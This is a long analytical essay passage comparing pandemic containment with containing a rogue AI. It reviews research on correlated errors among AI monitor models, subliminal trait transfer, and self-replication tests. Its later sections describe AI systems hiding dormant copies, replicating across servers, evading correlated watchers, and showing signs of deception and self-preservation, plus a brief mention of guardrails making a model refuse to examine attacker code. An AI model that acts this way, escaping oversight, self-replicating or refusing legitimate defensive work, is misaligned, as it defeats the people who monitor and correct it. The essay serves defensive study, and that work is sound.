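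Rich countries had a strong interest in helping to eradicate smallpox, because as long as it survived anywhere, they had to keep protecting themselves. In 1972, a pilgrim returning from Iraq brought it to Yugoslavia, where 175 people caught it and 35 died. The government vaccinated about 18 million people to stop the outbreak. In 1968 alone, the United States spent about $150 million protecting itself against smallpox, even though it no longer had the disease. The worldwide eradication programme cost about $300 million, of which foreign donors paid roughly a third. Most countries with smallpox were, in Barrett's terms, willing to eliminate it but too poor to do so, which is the easiest kind of holdout to deal with.

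The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to eradicate smallpox despite the Cold War. The Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which withstood tropical heat. The United States sent money and CDC staff, and an American, Donald Henderson, ran the programme from WHO's headquarters. Neither superpower had anything to gain from smallpox persisting in countries allied with the other.

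At first, the programme relied on vaccinating whole populations. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, a team led by the American epidemiologist William Foege was short of vaccine, so instead it found each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. This approach, known as ring vaccination, stopped transmission there while more than half the population was still unvaccinated.

Suppose each patient infects five others in a population without immunity, and the vaccine works perfectly. The disease dies out if the average patient infects fewer than one person, so mass vaccination must reach more than 80 per cent of the population. In ring vaccination, health workers instead find every patient and vaccinate a share q of the people that patient would otherwise have infected, so the patient infects 5 × (1 − q) people. Again q must exceed 80 per cent, but this is 80 per cent of each patient's contacts,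 perhaps a few dozen people. Ring vaccination therefore uses much less vaccine, but health workers must find nearly every case.

Smallpox made that unusually easy. Almost every patient had a recognisable rash, and people rarely passed on the disease before they felt ill. Vaccination worked even a few days after exposure, and the virus had no animal hosts. Searchers in India went from house to house with pictures of the rash. India also paid people for reporting cases, and in 1978 WHO offered 1,000 dollars worldwide for a report that led to a confirmed case. Southern African countries, by contrast, suffered for reporting Omicron.

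Laboratories still held the smallpox virus after the disease was eradicated. In 1978 it infected and killed a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England. WHO persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over, and the number known to hold the virus fell from more than 70 in the mid-1970s to two by 1984, one American and one Soviet. In 2014, staff clearing a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and the virus in two of them could still grow. Even with willing governments, the decades-long campaign had not accounted for every sample.

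### Why polio has lasted

The campaign against polio began in 1988, when the disease paralysed an estimated 350,000 people a year. The original deadline for eradication was 2000. The campaign has cost about 20 billion dollars and cut cases by more than 99 per cent. But wild polio never stopped circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where combined cases rose from 12 in 2023 to 99 in 2024.

Polio is difficult to contain mainly because it is hard to detect. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, and most of the others cause no symptoms. The chance that 100 infections in a row paralyse nobody is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61 per cent. By the time doctors notice a case, the virus has often been spreading for weeks, so vaccinating only the people around the patient is not enough. Health workers instead have to vaccinate nearly every child several times and look for the virus in sewage. The live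 virus in the oral vaccine can also mutate and start outbreaks where too few children are immune.

A few refusals can therefore undo a lot of work. In 2003, leaders in several northern Nigerian states suspended vaccination over rumours that the vaccine caused infertility, and polio spread from Nigeria to about twenty countries that had been free of it. In 2011, the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination campaign in Pakistan to hunt for Osama bin Laden. Militants then banned polio vaccination in areas they controlled, and gunmen have killed many vaccinators. Money does little to solve these problems. The areas where polio survives are havens in the sense used for a rogue AI, because the people in charge cannot or will not let anyone clear them.

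### The rules since COVID-19

WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, and the amendments took effect in September 2025. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for diseases that are spreading widely, or are likely to, and threaten to overwhelm health systems. They also require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the Regulations. The Independent Panel's *It’s time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) credits the amendments with improving detection and countries' access to money and medical supplies.

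These changes probably would not have prevented the inaction of February 2020. Governments did not respond to the international alarm already in effect, and the split in WHO's committee was a reason to add an earlier, lower level of alarm rather than a higher one. A new committee will oversee how countries apply the Regulations, but it may only advise and assist them, not punish them.

WHO's members also adopted a Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, although it will bind only countries that ratify it. In its most ambitious part, countries would quickly share pathogen samples and genetic sequences, and in return participating manufacturers would offer WHO a fifth of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. This reward for sharing might offset some of the harm that travel bans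 do to the countries that share.

Countries cannot put the Agreement into effect until they finish an annex on how pathogen access and benefit sharing would work. In *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, Buder (2026) reports that the World Health Assembly extended the talks by a year in May 2026 and that two rival plans emerged in July. Under the African countries' plan, each country or region would keep control of its samples and data, and manufacturers would have to accept conditions for using the data and sign a contract with WHO before getting access. The European Union prefers to link existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different kinds of access for different users.

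A country that gives away a pathogen's genetic sequence has little left to bargain with, and COVID-19 gave poor countries good reason to want contracts in advance. But the European Union and other industrialised countries reasonably worry that strict conditions from the earliest stages of research would slow it down and encourage companies to get their data elsewhere. When Holmes put the new coronavirus's genome online in January 2020, laboratories could start work without signing anything. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that, at a meeting in November 2026, Pakistan replied for its region that a sequence being available somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they get back.

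In September, negotiators were still discussing basic matters such as what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). The November meeting ended without a finished annex. *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026) gives the new target as the Assembly of May 2027, two years after the Agreement's adoption. Even then, 60 countries must ratify the Agreement before it takes effect.

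The United States will probably not be one of them. In January 2025 President Trump ended its part in the negotiations and ordered its withdrawal from WHO, which took effect a year later. The government also rejected the amended Regulations. The United States had been WHO's largest funder, and WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to 4.2 billion dollars. American scientists can still read sequences that others publish, and American manufacturers could in principle sign contracts with WHO. But the United States, which ranked first for preparedness in 2019 and supplied money, staff and a director for the campaign against smallpox, now has no vote on how the rest of the world organises its response to the next pandemic.

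## How far the pandemic comparison holds for AI

People expect a gradual AI takeoff to let institutions learn from earlier, weaker AI systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the problem is serious. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, written during the first wave of COVID-19, Krakovna argued that governments had all three advantages against the virus and mostly wasted them.

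Governments had experience of SARS, but COVID-19 could spread from people without symptoms, and many of the lessons did not carry over. Most Western governments wasted at least a month's warning from China. As late as March 2020, many people still compared the virus to flu. People who wanted to act early risked looking panicky, while those who dismissed the danger looked prudent. Krakovna expects the same with AI, where sceptics can also dismiss each advance as not real AI.

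In what appears to be her own later review of the post, Krakovna added that Britain delayed locking down against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas". She also thought governments had reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that small AI disasters could teach institutions to handle similar ones. The Omicron travel bans showed, however, that a faster response is not always a better one. Computer security has a similarly mixed record. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* recounts how an early computer worm led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, but such teams could not stop a much faster worm in 2003.

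Moderate takeoff includes both takeoffs that last months and slower ones. Krakovna first meant to compare the pandemic with a takeoff lasting months. She later explained that the response during 2020 is the better guide to a takeoff of that length, and the world's readiness before 2020 to a slower one.

### Objections to the comparison

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, summarised the post in the Alignment Newsletter in June 2020 and disagreed with much of it. He expected the causes of misalignment to stay much the same as systems became more powerful, so people could study them early. COVID-19, he said, had instead brought new problems such as worldwide supply shortages. Krakovna replied that anyone planning for a respiratory pandemic could have foreseen the shortages. Shah accepted another commenter's point that governments had also failed at familiar tasks.

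Shah also noted that most institutions acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March 2020. This was too slow for the virus, but he expected a gradual takeoff to leave several years for decisions. A moderate takeoff may leave much less time. Confirmed cases outside China grew in February 2020 at a rate that would multiply an outbreak almost 6,000-fold in two months. If the useful output of the best AI model doubled every month, it would grow only fourfold in that time. Two months might therefore be quick enough to pass a rule about the next generation of models, but much too slow to stop a rogue AI that can copy itself in an afternoon.

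Shah's most important objection was that alignment researchers hope to prevent failures in powerful systems by learning from failures in weak ones, rather than rely on institutions to mobilise after a powerful system has failed. The fair comparison would then be with efforts before 2020 to prevent pandemics. Krakovna answered that people can prevent some pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah agreed, but thought nobody could rule them out altogether. His objection matters a great deal for AI risk as a whole, but less for containment, which begins only once prevention has failed.

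Matthew Barnett, another commenter, thought the pandemic was more like a sudden takeoff, because the virus appeared without warning and it took months of careful analysis to establish that it was worse than flu. He expected AI to do a lot of economically important work long before it became dangerous, so its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. Others replied that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had given plenty of warning of a pandemic. Krakovna agreed that AI's economic effects would be obvious, but doubted that people would infer danger from them. For example, someone whose household robot had never tried to take over the world might see no danger in AI.

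Events since then fit her view somewhat better. In February 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer wrote in *Something big is happening in AI* that people were still in the "this seems overblown" phase, though he was writing about AI's disruption of ordinary life, not rogue AI. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* describes the response to earlier signs of AI deception and attempted escape as "a collective shrug", partly because those signs appeared in contrived laboratory tests. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a former British official told Common Dreams it was a "quintessential warning shot", while *What Makes a Warning Shot?* expresses surprise that anyone was surprised. Barnett may still be right that AI will develop gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also considers a gradual loss of control most likely, but a gradual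 loss could leave people with no single event to react to.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, was more pessimistic than Krakovna. He predicted that AI risk would become a partisan issue and that a dangerous AI would easily find human allies to obstruct the response. He argued that competent institutions would then require deep reforms of democratic politics, which somebody would already have made if they were easy. Krakovna suggested that fairly powerful AI might help improve institutions before anything more dangerous arrived, but she was unsure how well this would work. Dai's point about allies matters for containment because a host that profits from a rogue AI's business could become an ally without knowing it.

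Another commenter expected several companies to have similar technology two years before the decisive transition. Some would be as cautious as New Zealand and Singapore were about COVID-19, and others would be politically unable to slow down. But New Zealand could keep the virus out for long periods by closing its border. A cautious AI company cannot protect its customers this way, because a rival's rogue AI can attack them over the internet. Differences in caution are therefore more dangerous among AI companies than they were among countries.

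### Late but strong reactions

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a post from June 2020, is more hopeful. (X-risks, or existential risks, threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future.) The post agrees that governments planned badly, but says that people reacted more strongly than its author had expected once the danger was close. Behavioural scientists advising the British government had doubted that the public would obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected. Even where governments did little, people became more careful when cases rose and less careful when they fell, which kept R, the average number of people each patient infects, close to 1. European lockdowns lowered R to between 0.6 and 0.8.

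Whether such a reaction is enough depends on the threat. Suppose it prevents three-quarters of infections. If each patient would otherwise have infected three people, R falls to 0.75 and the outbreak shrinks, but if each would have infected eight, R falls only to 2 and the outbreak keeps growing. The writer imagined a similar reaction in an AI takeoff lasting a couple of years, in which people ignore smaller disasters and then suddenly demand bans, either just before the crisis or just too late.

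One commenter objected that staying at home also protected the person who did it. A company that switches off its AI takes the loss itself, while most of the benefit goes to others, so late reactions to AI might be weaker. Another commenter argued that restrictions on AI would last only a few years, because better algorithms would let developers get more out of the same machines.

*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* looks back on the whole pandemic and recommends expecting the median outcome of a crisis, which would be neither extinction nor a triumph of competent government. A critic replied that if most possible outcomes are fatal, so is the median one. The pandemic cannot settle this, because it never threatened to kill everyone. The paper's other conclusions are more useful. COVID-19 soon became impossible to eradicate, although it brought no benefits. AI is useful, so the paper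 predicts that people will keep it even after it has killed millions, rely on imperfect fixes, and argue about it amid much misinformation. This is plausible for AI in general, but people can contain one rogue system without giving up AI.

AI's usefulness also gives companies and states a reason to keep racing after a disaster, whereas nobody gained a lead by spreading the virus. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this race. In a simplified version, the winner gains V, everyone loses D in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is p whoever wins. Winning is worth V − pD and losing is worth −pD, so the advantage of winning is V, however large D is. An accident that made everyone raise their estimate of D would therefore not reduce the incentive to race, and would increase it if each competitor thought its own AI safer than its rival's. But the calculation leaves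 out an agreement to stop, which would become more attractive as D rose. The paper also acknowledges that a severe enough accident might lead regulators to change the payoffs, for example by making companies liable for the harm.

### Where AI differs from a virus

A rogue AI could look for the weakest targets, whereas a virus does not choose its victims. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, showed that this difference changes how defenders should divide their resources. Suppose defenders have 40 units of effort to protect a hospital network, where a failure would cause a loss of 100, and a power company, where it would cause a loss of 80. Each unit reduces the loss by 2 at the hospitals or by 1 at the power company. If chance decides which one fails, with equal odds, defenders should put all their effort into the hospitals. The loss would then be 20 at the hospitals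 or 80 at the power company, an average of 50. But an attacker would choose the power company and cause a loss of 80. If the defenders split their effort evenly, the loss is 60 wherever the attacker strikes. A rogue AI therefore gives defenders more reason than a virus does to protect weak organisations, and so to spread defensive tools widely.

A rogue AI could also hide on purpose. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that researchers have already seen early signs of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in advanced models. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that a contained AI might leave dormant copies on many devices and restart them when restrictions end. Infections also rose when governments lifted lockdowns too early, but not because the virus had planned it. Planning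 makes a rogue AI harder to contain in most respects, but it may also allow deterrence, which is impossible with a virus. Gruetzemacher suggests that strong defences might deter an AI that is weighing up whether it could take control.

Software can spread much faster than disease. In January 2003, the Slammer worm initially doubled every 8.5 seconds and reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Confirmed COVID-19 cases in February 2020 took about 49,000 times as long to double. However, Slammer was only 376 bytes long, while a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1.5 terabytes, takes 20 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. That is slow for a worm, and a hosting company might notice the transfer, but it still leaves people very little time to coordinate a response.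 A rogue AI could also write small worms to seize machines for it. Princeton CITP's *Spread of the Slammer/Sapphire Worm* concluded that only a widely installed automatic shutdown procedure could stop something like Slammer. Adding more human watchers would hardly help in the first ten minutes.

Repairs can spread quickly too. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine took most of a year, whereas a software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days and send the fix everywhere at almost no cost. But defenders benefit only if they install the fix, while a rogue AI benefits from faster copying immediately. Microsoft had published a repair for the flaw that the Slammer worm exploited six months before the worm appeared, and many owners still had not installed it.

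Machines also lack natural immunity. People who recover from an infection usually have some protection, so an outbreak eventually runs short of people to infect. But a server restored with the same flawed software is as vulnerable as before. Fixing the flaw permanently blocks one route of attack, but a capable AI may find another. Defenders therefore cannot expect an outbreak of rogue copies to end on its own, although it could run short of suitable servers.

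Unlike a virus, an AI needs data centres, networks and electricity, all of which people can cut off. If it runs on its developer's machines, or depends on a model the developer hosts, the developer can stop running that model. This gives people trying to contain the AI a large advantage, which is greatest when few companies run the most capable models. They lose that advantage if the AI has copied its parameters elsewhere or began as an open-weight model, and it helps little if the developer has not noticed the problem or refuses to interrupt its customers' service.

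Defenders' tools should also improve during a takeoff, as each new model helps them find flaws and recognise suspicious activity. But the AI that improves defence may also make the next rogue AI more capable, whereas better vaccine factories do not make a virus more infectious. How much defenders benefit depends on how soon they get the new models, and on whether those models overlook the same things as the rogue AI.

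### Which lessons survive

The pandemic lesson that applies best to AI is to decide who will act before anyone knows exactly what has gone wrong. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that the systems for nuclear accidents, pandemics and cyberattacks all include advance commitments to notify others, compatible procedures, and permanent forums for coordinating a response. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, governments adopted treaties on early notification and assistance within five months, through an international agency that already existed. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) applies similar thinking to a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud machines. Governments can work out now who would detect the copying, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers that agency would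 need, without predicting when it will happen.

Mengesha gives three reasons why this is harder for AI. AI incidents do not fit neatly into categories, as disease outbreaks and reactor accidents usually do. They may also become too severe and unfold too fast for institutions to learn by trial and error, which is how the older systems developed. And AI institutions have to build trust and common procedures before the kind of disaster that usually persuades governments to create them.

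Public health also has useful experience with unreliable counts. If reports of an AI problem triple, the problem may have become more common, more people may be using AI, or journalists may be paying more attention. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for changes in AI use and media attention with statistical methods from disease surveillance. The statistics were not enough by themselves, but experts could use them to judge whether a type of harm was rare, growing quickly or under control. This works best for harms that happen many times. In their data on self-driving cars, reports arrived an average of 170 days after the incident, by which time a moderate takeoff might be nearly over.

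Rewarding people who report a problem is useful for AI as well as for pandemics, because a company that admits losing control of a model may lose customers and damage its reputation. Ring vaccination, which contained smallpox by vaccinating the contacts of infected people, is harder to copy, because a rogue AI may look like any other customer and can reach machines on another continent as easily as nearby ones.

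Societies eventually learned to live with COVID-19 because vaccines and earlier infections made it less deadly for most people. Their ability to live with a rogue AI that survived in a few havens would depend on whether it could improve. If it cannot improve while the useful output of defenders' best models doubles every month, those models will be 64 times as productive after six months, and the rogue AI may become little more than a nuisance. But if it can retrain itself or steal newer models, it could become harder to remove with each month it spends in a haven.

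## Experiments on whether different AI models fail independently

In the worked example of containment, thirty watchers almost always noticed a rogue AI unless they shared a blind spot. The 30 per cent chance of a shared blind spot was invented, but since 2025 several groups have measured how often different AI models make the same mistakes. Most use exam questions because the answers are easy to mark.

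Simple agreement is a poor measure, since two excellent models mostly agree because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this by comparing how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how accurate each one is:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

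Two independent models can agree on a four-option question by both being right or by both picking the same one of the three wrong answers. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the probability of chance agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/3. This is 65 per cent for two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time. If they actually agree on 75 per cent of questions, their similarity is 0.28. Two models that are each right half the time would agree by chance on only 33 per cent of questions, so agreeing on 75 per cent would give them a similarity of 0.63. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that very slightly favour different options still count as similar.

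Goel et al. sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend. If the trend continues during a takeoff, the models that watchers use will make more similar mistakes as they improve.

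The same group had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge from Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67 per cent of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had been right more often on the multiple-choice version (51 per cent against 41). A watcher might similarly be too lenient towards a rogue AI that resembles it.

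*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guessing. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

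In that second set, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture (the model's basic design) raised it by 7.6. In the first set, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. More accurate pairs of models agreed more on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time, although the researchers knew of no connection between them, so monitors bought from two different companies may still make the same mistakes.

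### American and Chinese models

Newer tests that include Chinese models have mostly confirmed these results. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.7. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model based on how often each pair of models failed together predicted that all 67 would fail about 2.3 per cent. The size of the gap is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems, but Chen found a similar gap in programming.

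The form of the question also made a difference. For each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was right. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, there were 10 questions that every model failed. This is worrying for containment because a security team investigating an odd flow of data isn't given a list of possible explanations to choose from.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven American, Chinese and French developers. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means two models always fail together. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. France's Mistral Large 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.56.

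Chinese and American models do fail differently on some subjects. *CIBuzzBench* (2026) asked six models to match Chinese internet slang with English expressions. When the American models were wrong, they mostly chose expressions with a similar use but the wrong shade of meaning, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max were more easily misled by literal translations. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) asked about peoples who live on both sides of a border, such as the Lahu. DeepSeek and Qwen models made an error the paper calls political substitution, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. Both of the models tested first failed on three questions, but the three models added later consistently failed on only one of those. More watchers can therefore catch some failures that others miss, at least where language or politics has shaped what the models learned. None of these four studies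 tested whether American and Chinese models overlook the same intrusions.

### Traits that pass between models

Models can also become alike because developers often train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher". In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on traits that are not visible in the training data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything else it wrote. A student trained on those numbers often named the same animal as its favourite. This mostly did not happen when the teacher and student came from different base models (the models developers start from before further training).

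Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) found that it disappeared when they trained the whole student model instead of using LoRA, which trains a small add-on to save compute. They also found that it usually weakened or vanished if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) produced it in a small model while training all of its parameters.

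Tang and her co-authors also found that a preference can pass between models that don't share a base model, though sharing one helps a great deal. When teacher and student started as the same model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control model in 97 per cent of runs, typically rising by 35 percentage points in those runs. When the two had different starting parameters and were trained on their data in a different order, this happened in 19 per cent of runs, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested transfer from a Chinese model, Qwen, to an American one, Llama. After training on numbers from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, another Qwen model named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. A Llama model did so in only a few per cent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

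A preference for cats is very different from a goal that makes an AI dangerous. But if misaligned goals passed between models in the same way, checking the training data for suspicious content would not be enough to stop them. Thirty watchers who had all adapted the same open-weight model would be more exposed to this risk than thirty using unrelated models.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Watchers may have the same weaknesses even if each chooses its tools sensibly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that firms which all adopt the same hiring algorithm can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is better than each firm's own judgement.

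Suppose two hosting companies could both see signs of the same rogue AI. Each has its own detector, which catches 75 per cent of such cases, and the two detectors fail independently, so at least one company notices 93.75 per cent of the time. A supplier then offers a detector that catches 90 per cent. If one company buys it, the chance that at least one notices rises to 97.5 per cent. If the other buys it too, they miss the same cases and the chance falls to 90 per cent, which is lower than before either bought it. The second company still has little reason to regret the purchase, because its own detection rate has risen from 75 to 90 per cent.

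Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market using real CVs, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms chose independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none, which is roughly the share expected from five or six firms choosing independently. However, some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so some of the shared rejections were probably correct.

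*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds a limit to the total loss from monoculture in one model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. But part of the loss in hiring is made up because someone else gets the job when every firm rejects a good applicant, and nothing similar makes up for the loss when every watcher misses a rogue AI.

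### An effective number of watchers

A formula from survey statistics converts a correlation into an equivalent number of independent watchers. If k watchers' errors all correlate with one another at ρ, then averaging their verdicts is only as reliable as averaging the verdicts of

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli's nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their errors correlated at 0.391 on average. They were therefore worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Thirty models with the same correlation would be worth 2.4, and no number of them could be worth more than 1/ρ, or 2.6.

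All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Kohli calculated that if their errors were independent, this would happen on fewer than one item. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some items were ambiguous, and the "right" answer was the one most of 100 people had given. However, Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth four to six independent judges on the same kinds of item, so ambiguity probably does not fully explain the models' shared errors.

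The numbers are similar or lower on other tasks. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), the closest to security work, found that five models sorting software packages were worth 1.6 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that thirty rough numerical estimates from different small models were worth 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

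This effective number is useful when watchers vote, but only one watcher has to succeed for a rogue AI to be noticed. The risk therefore depends on how often all the watchers fail together, which Chen proves cannot be determined from correlations between pairs. In one of Chen's models, a case has probability π of being so hard that every watcher misses it, and otherwise each watcher misses it independently with probability α. All m watchers then miss it with probability π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

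We can apply this to the watchers in the worked example, who each had a 20 per cent chance of noticing. If their misses correlated at 0.391, as the errors of Kohli's judges did, π would be 61 per cent and α 49 per cent. Three watchers would then notice 34 per cent of the time and thirty would notice 39 per cent, compared with 49 and 99.9 per cent if their misses were independent. But if cases varied gradually from easy to hard, following a beta distribution with the same average and correlation, thirty watchers would notice 66 per cent of the time. Adding watchers could therefore be almost useless or fairly valuable at the same measured correlation, so researchers also need to count how often whole groups fail.

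### Choosing watchers that differ

Buying models from different developers might seem an easy way to reduce shared failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, by measuring how often two models accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors correlate at ρ, both accept the same one with probability

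p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The models' verdicts were read from their internal activity rather than their written answers. With one reading method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, shared errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

The formula shows why the gain was so small. Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims. Reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. But if getting that lower correlation means using a second model that accepts 25 per cent of false claims, the share is 9.5 per cent, almost the same as before. A defender choosing a second model should therefore consider its accuracy as well as its origin.

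Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had more success with a different way of choosing models. They used a compression program to compare 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts. If two models' replies take up much less space when compressed together than separately, the models probably write in similar ways. Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but the method requires no answer key or access to the models' internals.

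Defenders can also find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is larger than 72 and that it is smaller. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and these become a larger proportion of shared errors as models learn to avoid contradicting themselves.

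### From test questions to real networks

Every model in these experiments saw the same questions, whereas real watchers see different evidence and have different staff, instructions and software. A hosting company might see a burst of new accounts while a bank sees stolen card details. Even if both use the same model, one may have a clue that the other lacks, so their failures could be less correlated than the tests suggest. However, models have usually trained on thousands of questions like those in an exam, while there are very few examples of escaped AIs to learn from. If all models lack the same examples, they may fail together more often on the real task.

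Most of these tests also provide little information about false alarms, which matter a lot when real cases are rare. Suppose one account in a million belongs to a rogue AI, and a watcher flags that account 90 per cent of the time and each innocent account 1 per cent of the time. Among a million accounts, it raises about 10,000 false alarms and at most one real one. A second model would be very useful for sorting through these alarms if it made different mistakes, but much less useful if it flagged the same innocent accounts. A model that recognises an attack in a test may also be no help to an investigator, for example if its guardrails make it refuse to examine the attacker's code.

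### Tests of self-replication

A rogue AI that goes undetected is much harder to contain if it can copy itself onto other people's machines. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes tests of this ability from a set called RepliBench. On 11 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were better at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. A real rogue AI would have to do all of this in sequence without being caught. If it had an independent 60 per cent chance of success at each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time.

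Models have improved quickly at the later stages. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested whether models could break into vulnerable servers and install working copies of themselves. Within about a year, the success rate rose from 6 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to 81 per cent with Opus 4.6, and from zero with OpenAI's GPT-5 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, copied itself in a chain across four machines on three continents without human help.

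That Qwen model has 27 billion parameters and takes up 13.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, less than a hundredth of the space Kimi K3.1 Pro needs. It could run on a good gaming computer, so it could hide on far more machines than a frontier model could, though it is much less capable.

Higher success rates also give defenders fewer chances to notice an attack. For the number of copies to grow, each copy must attack 17 machines if 6 per cent of attacks succeed, but only two if 81 per cent succeed. If defenders had an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing each attack, they would have a 58 per cent chance of noticing at least one of 17 attacks, but only a 10 per cent chance of noticing at least one of two.

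A model that can break into a vulnerable test server may still fail against a well-defended company. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed RepliBench and another 2025 study and judged that they gave opposing evidence on whether models were close to replicating by themselves. Neither study had shown that a model could keep replicating for long while also finding resources and avoiding detection. The newer experiment goes further because its copies made copies of their own. But installing a copy doesn't show that a model could keep it running for weeks while the host looks for unpaid bills and unexplained traffic.

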